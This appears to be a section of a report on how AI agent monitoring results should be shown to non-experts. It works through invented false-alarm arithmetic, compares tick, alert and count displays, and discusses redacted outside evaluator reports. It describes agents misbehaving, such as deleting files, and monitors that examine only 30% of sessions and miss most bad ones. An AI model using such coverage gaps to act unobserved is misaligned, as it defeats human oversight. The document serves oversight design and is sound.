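These participants had seen only one answer, so if it was wrong, they had seen the chatbot fail every time. An incident notice usually concerns one failure among many uses, so it should reduce trust much less. If people react to notices as strongly as these participants reacted to a mistake, which is an extrapolation, a company that reports every incident could lose more trust than a company with a worse system that reports none.

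## How should the results of AI monitoring be shown to people who are not experts?

Some organisations let AI agents answer email, move files and write software. They use a second program, called a monitor, to read the record of what an agent did and raise an alert if something looks wrong. Many people who see the results have never worked on such a system. An office worker may get an alert about the agent that handles her inbox, or a "no problems found" notice. Her manager may get a monthly safety score. Journalists and legislators are more likely to read an outside evaluator's report.

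None of the experiments described so far tested how these readers understand monitoring results, so most advice about displays is inferred from other settings. The arithmetic of false alarms applies to any monitor with the same error rates. Studies of browser warnings are fairly comparable because they involve software alerts and real decisions. Studies of social media labels are less comparable, because someone scrolling past a stranger's post has little at stake, whereas a manager can open the agent's log and may have to answer for what she does next. She will probably pay more attention to an alert than a scroller pays to a label, but she may also see far more false alarms.

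### A month of alerts

As an invented example, suppose an organisation's agents complete 100,000 sessions in a month, where a session is one continuous piece of work. In 100 of them, or 1 in 1,000, the agent does something it shouldn't, such as deleting a customer's files. The monitor examines 30% of sessions, chosen at random. It catches 80% of the bad sessions it examines and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones.

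| | Bad sessions | Good sessions | All sessions | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examined, alert | 24 | 300 | 324 | 7.4% |
| Examined, no alert | 6 | 29,670 | 29,676 | 0.02% |
| Not examined | 70 | 69,930 | 70,000 | 0.1% |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Only about 7% of the monitor's alerts are correct. It rarely flags a good session, but there are 999 good sessions for every bad one, so false alerts far outnumber correct ones.

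An alert still raises the chance that a session was bad from 0.1% to 7.4%, which is enough to justify opening the log but not accusing anyone. The 7.4% figure depends on how common bad sessions are. If 1 session in 100 were bad, instead of 1 in 1,000, about 45% of the same monitor's alerts would be right.

A summary score can hide all of this. The monitor correctly judges 29,694 of the 30,000 sessions, so its makers could truthfully advertise it as 99% accurate. But a monitor that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 30 bad sessions.

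### The green tick and the bare alert

Now suppose the organisation's software puts a green tick on every session without an alert. The risk in a ticked session is about 0.076%, compared with 0.1% before monitoring. But a user who sees a tick may well assume that her session was checked. The risk in a session that was checked and raised no alert is only 0.02%, so she would be underestimating her risk almost fourfold. The monitor never examined 70 of the 76 bad sessions that carry a tick. Readers of news feeds can make the same mistake by overestimating how many posts fact-checkers have seen.

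A "no problems found" notice can be just as misleading. A smaller firm might run 1,000 sessions a month with the same monitor. Before seeing any results, its manager should estimate a 63% chance of at least one bad session that month. If staff investigate every alert, typically about three, and find that all of them are false, the chance that the month contained a bad session is still 53%.

That calculation assumes that the manager already knows how common bad sessions are. If she doesn't, she learns little about the rate from a month without findings. Examining 300 sessions with an 80% catch rate gives about as much information as 240 perfect checks. To estimate the highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence, a standard shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean checks. Here that gives 1.25%, more than 12 times the true rate.

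A bare alert, such as "Agent misconduct detected", misleads in the other direction. A manager in the larger organisation who believed every alert would be wrong 300 times a month. She would probably soon stop believing them. There is about a 40% chance that the first 12 alerts she opens are all false, and by then she may have stopped reading them carefully.

### Counts with the coverage stated

The organisation could instead give its manager a short statement:

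> We examined 30,000 of this month's 100,000 sessions, chosen at random. The monitor raised 324 alerts, and staff who checked them confirmed 24 problems. We estimate that about 76 more went undetected, about 70 of them in sessions we did not examine.

An organisation can estimate the total number of bad sessions from the monitor's coverage and catch rate. A monitor that examines 30% of sessions and catches 80% of the bad ones among them finds 24% of all bad sessions, so 24 confirmed problems suggest about 100 in total. The organisation can measure the catch rate by giving the monitor test sessions with known problems. Even if that rate is exactly right, 24 confirmed problems could by chance come from a total of anywhere from about 60 to 150, so a careful organisation would show the range.

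Psychologists call counts of this kind natural frequencies. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage gave 60 students problems such as working out what a positive mammogram means. The students reasoned correctly on 16% of the problems that used percentages and 46% of those that used counts. McDowell and Jacobs's (2017) meta-analysis of 35 articles found a similar advantage for counts but much lower success rates, about 4% with percentages and 24% with counts.

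This evidence is moderately relevant to AI monitoring. The calculation is the same, but the problems were often medical, and the studies mostly measured whether people could calculate an answer, not whether they made a better decision. The low success rates matter as much as the improvement. If three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong when given counts, a display should show that about 7 in 100 alerts are real instead of leaving readers to do the division.

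A count of problems should also appear with the share of sessions examined. Suppose a rival organisation has the same number of sessions and the same number of bad ones, but examines only 3% of its sessions. It would find two or three problems instead of 24, and a journalist comparing the two totals would conclude that the less careful organisation was about ten times safer.

### Six rules and their costs

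The table lists some rules for displays, with the nearest evidence for each.

| Rule | Nearest evidence | How close is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Mark "not checked" apart from "checked, nothing found" | The arithmetic above, and headlines with "TRUE" and "FALSE" stamps | The arithmetic applies directly, but the headlines are distant |
| State the finding as well as its source | Account badges and seals on AI products | Distant for badges, closer for seals |
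| Say what to do next | Notices beside AI answers | Fairly close |
| Keep alerts few | Browser and app warnings | Fairly close |
| Correct errors visibly | Retracted stories and deepfake warnings | Distant |
| Let outsiders confirm genuine incidents | Fact-checks of political scandals | Distant |

Marking unchecked sessions means putting a third mark, perhaps a grey dash, on 70% of all sessions. That will worry some users, and a company that does it may look worse than a competitor that puts ticks on everything. Some users might avoid unchecked sessions that were good, much as people avoided unstamped headlines once others carried "TRUE" stamps. But with the grey dash, users would at least be cautious for the right reason, which is that the session wasn't checked.

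A message such as "Flagged by the safety monitor" gives the source of the warning but leaves the reader to guess what the monitor found. A better message would be "The agent deleted 14 files that you hadn't asked it to delete. The monitor found this automatically and nobody has confirmed it yet." However, details can expose private information. A specific accusation also does more harm than a vague one if it is false, which is why the example includes the fact that nobody has confirmed the finding.

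Advice on what to do next helps only if the reader can follow it. Bo and colleagues, for example, tested a notice that helped with logic questions but not with counting beans in a jar. For an office worker who can't read a technical log, "Open the list of deleted files and restore any you need" is better advice than "Please verify" because she can do it. She also needs the name of somebody to ask, since an instruction that suits most cases will be wrong for some.

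An organisation can reduce alerts by making the monitor stricter about when to raise one. Suppose a stricter setting catches 60% of the bad sessions and raises false alarms on only 0.1% of the good ones. The manager would then see 48 alerts a month instead of 324, and 18 of them (38%) would be right, but the monitor would miss six more bad sessions. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad session can do. Someone can fix a misfiled email when they notice it, but a payment to the wrong account may be impossible to recover.

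Specialists could instead check all 324 alerts and pass on only the 24 real problems. At ten minutes each, the checks would take 54 hours a month, or more than two hours for every problem found. They would also delay warnings, so the most serious alerts should probably still go straight to the person who can stop the agent.

When staff find that an alert was false, they should say so where the alert appeared and explain what happened, for example that the agent deleted the files because a colleague had asked it to empty the folder. A replacement explanation can help people stop believing a false one, although the evidence comes from studies that used written stories. Sending 300 corrections to everyone each month would create clutter, so it makes more sense to send each one to the people who saw the original alert and to publish the total.

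The high false-alarm rate is also a reason to require outside confirmation. When 93% of alerts are false, anyone caught by a true one can call it a false alarm and will usually be believed, so the monitor's errors create a liar's dividend. A confirmed incident therefore needs its own mark, with the name of a reviewer who doesn't work for the company and has seen the underlying records. In July 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, outlined the questions an outside investigation of an AI incident should answer and the access it might need.

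Outside reviewers can also confirm whether a problem has been fixed. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a report on an exercise in which METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR had not verified this. If a display showed only a green "fixed", readers couldn't tell whether an outsider had confirmed the repair or only the company had reported it. Outside checks take time and require companies to give up some confidentiality. There are also too few outside reviewers to check every incident at every company, so they would have to choose the serious ones.

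### Reports with missing evidence

Readers of an evaluator's report also have to interpret its omissions. In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had started giving a METR team the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. Evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes. But the company can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

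The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster.

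Readers can't tell whether a redacted passage contains a trade secret or something embarrassing. METR's terms help by allowing it to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. METR states that the report describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. As with a statement of a monitor's coverage, readers learn where the gaps are, even though they can't see what is in them. A report could also do this for each claim separately, as in this table, which uses Bot Mutiny's summary of the assessment.

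| Subject | What METR did | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|
| Overall rate of improvement | Estimated it at about twice the earlier rate | The estimate and its range, but not most of the key evidence |
| Bottlenecks and forecasts | Saw details | Only that the details exist |
| How Anthropic splits computing power between safety and capabilities | Planned a check, which Anthropic dropped partway through | Nothing, because METR reached no conclusion |

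The last row is "not checked", but someone summarizing it carelessly could easily write "METR found no problem with how Anthropic splits its computing power".

Counting redactions is a poor way to judge the evidence behind such reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review, has no redactions, even though Anthropic had the right to veto it. But Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based it only on the company's internal risk report and call it relatively lightweight. The heavily redacted assessment had more evidence behind it, drawing on about fifteen interviews and more than eleven weeks inside the company, from August to October.

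Even when a public report has no redactions, readers may not be able to check everything in it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier report from February 2026, drew on an internal draft and on answers to more than two dozen questions, and METR tried to mark where such evidence had informed its view. In a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) also read the unredacted original and assessed the redactions, including whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. This assessment is more useful to a non-expert than the company's reasons alone, because someone outside the company has compared those reasons with the hidden text.

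Accurate wording can still hide useful information. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's unpublished version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "Less than two" was accurate, but "roughly two" would have been more informative. A display that reports only which side of a threshold a number falls on has the same fault as the green tick, and printing the number with its range would fix it.

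In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A single traffic-light rating could not have shown both findings, because the first would be green and the second perhaps amber.

### What the assessors at OpenAI may say

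OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors who would work on site with the company. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the programme fell far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive had promised in September. One critic, Sydney Von Arx, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

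Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may publish results only for released models. If the published report finds no problems, the public shouldn't assume the same of the internal model. Transluce will also list what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted version, so at least one group outside the assessment can compare it with the published one.

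Apollo Research's staff can't publish what OpenAI employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such conditions an essential part of the deal.

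These are mostly rights to disclose, which are weaker than duties. If assessors had to say when a restriction changed their conclusions, silence would mean that none did. Where disclosure is optional, silence could also mean that they wanted to stay on good terms with the company. METR itself notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Silence would be easier to interpret if every assessor had to fill in a standard form with a line for "restrictions that affected our conclusions", where "none" was a possible answer.

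Legislators have already faced this problem. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic about the METR report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December, refusing to provide the unredacted text and accepting that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) responded the same day, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish evidence but doesn't prevent a committee from seeing it. Confidential access would let someone accountable to voters read the redacted text. The committee would probably need technical advisers to understand it, and everyone else would still have to trust the committee's account.

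### Do plain displays oversimplify?

An engineer could fairly object to the short statement about 100,000 sessions. The total of 24 problems counts a misfiled email the same as a leaked database. The 80% catch rate comes from test sessions, which may be easier to judge than real ones. The estimate of 76 undetected problems is valid only if the monitor chooses sessions at random.

Whether the sample is random can make a large difference to the estimate. Suppose the monitor picks sessions that look risky, and its 30% sample contains 60 of the 100 bad sessions. It would catch 48 of those 60. Someone who applied the formula for random selection would estimate 200 bad sessions in total, twice the real number.

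But a tick or a score simplifies far more than the short statement does, and readers have no way to notice. The objection is a good reason to say how the monitor chose its sessions, how many of the problems were serious, and how uncertain the estimate is, but a weaker reason to show everything. More detail can backfire, as word-by-word marks of uncertainty did in AI answers. A second page can give the full method for journalists and specialists, but many readers will never open it, so the first few lines must not mislead people who read nothing else.

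Researchers could test how the format affects managers' judgments by showing several hundred of them the same month of results as ticks and alerts, as a single score, or as counts with the coverage stated. Each manager would then estimate how many of the next 100 alerts were likely to be real, say whether anything had examined a particular session, and choose which logs to open in a spare hour. The last task matters most, because a manager could repeat the 7% figure correctly and still treat the next alert as proof.
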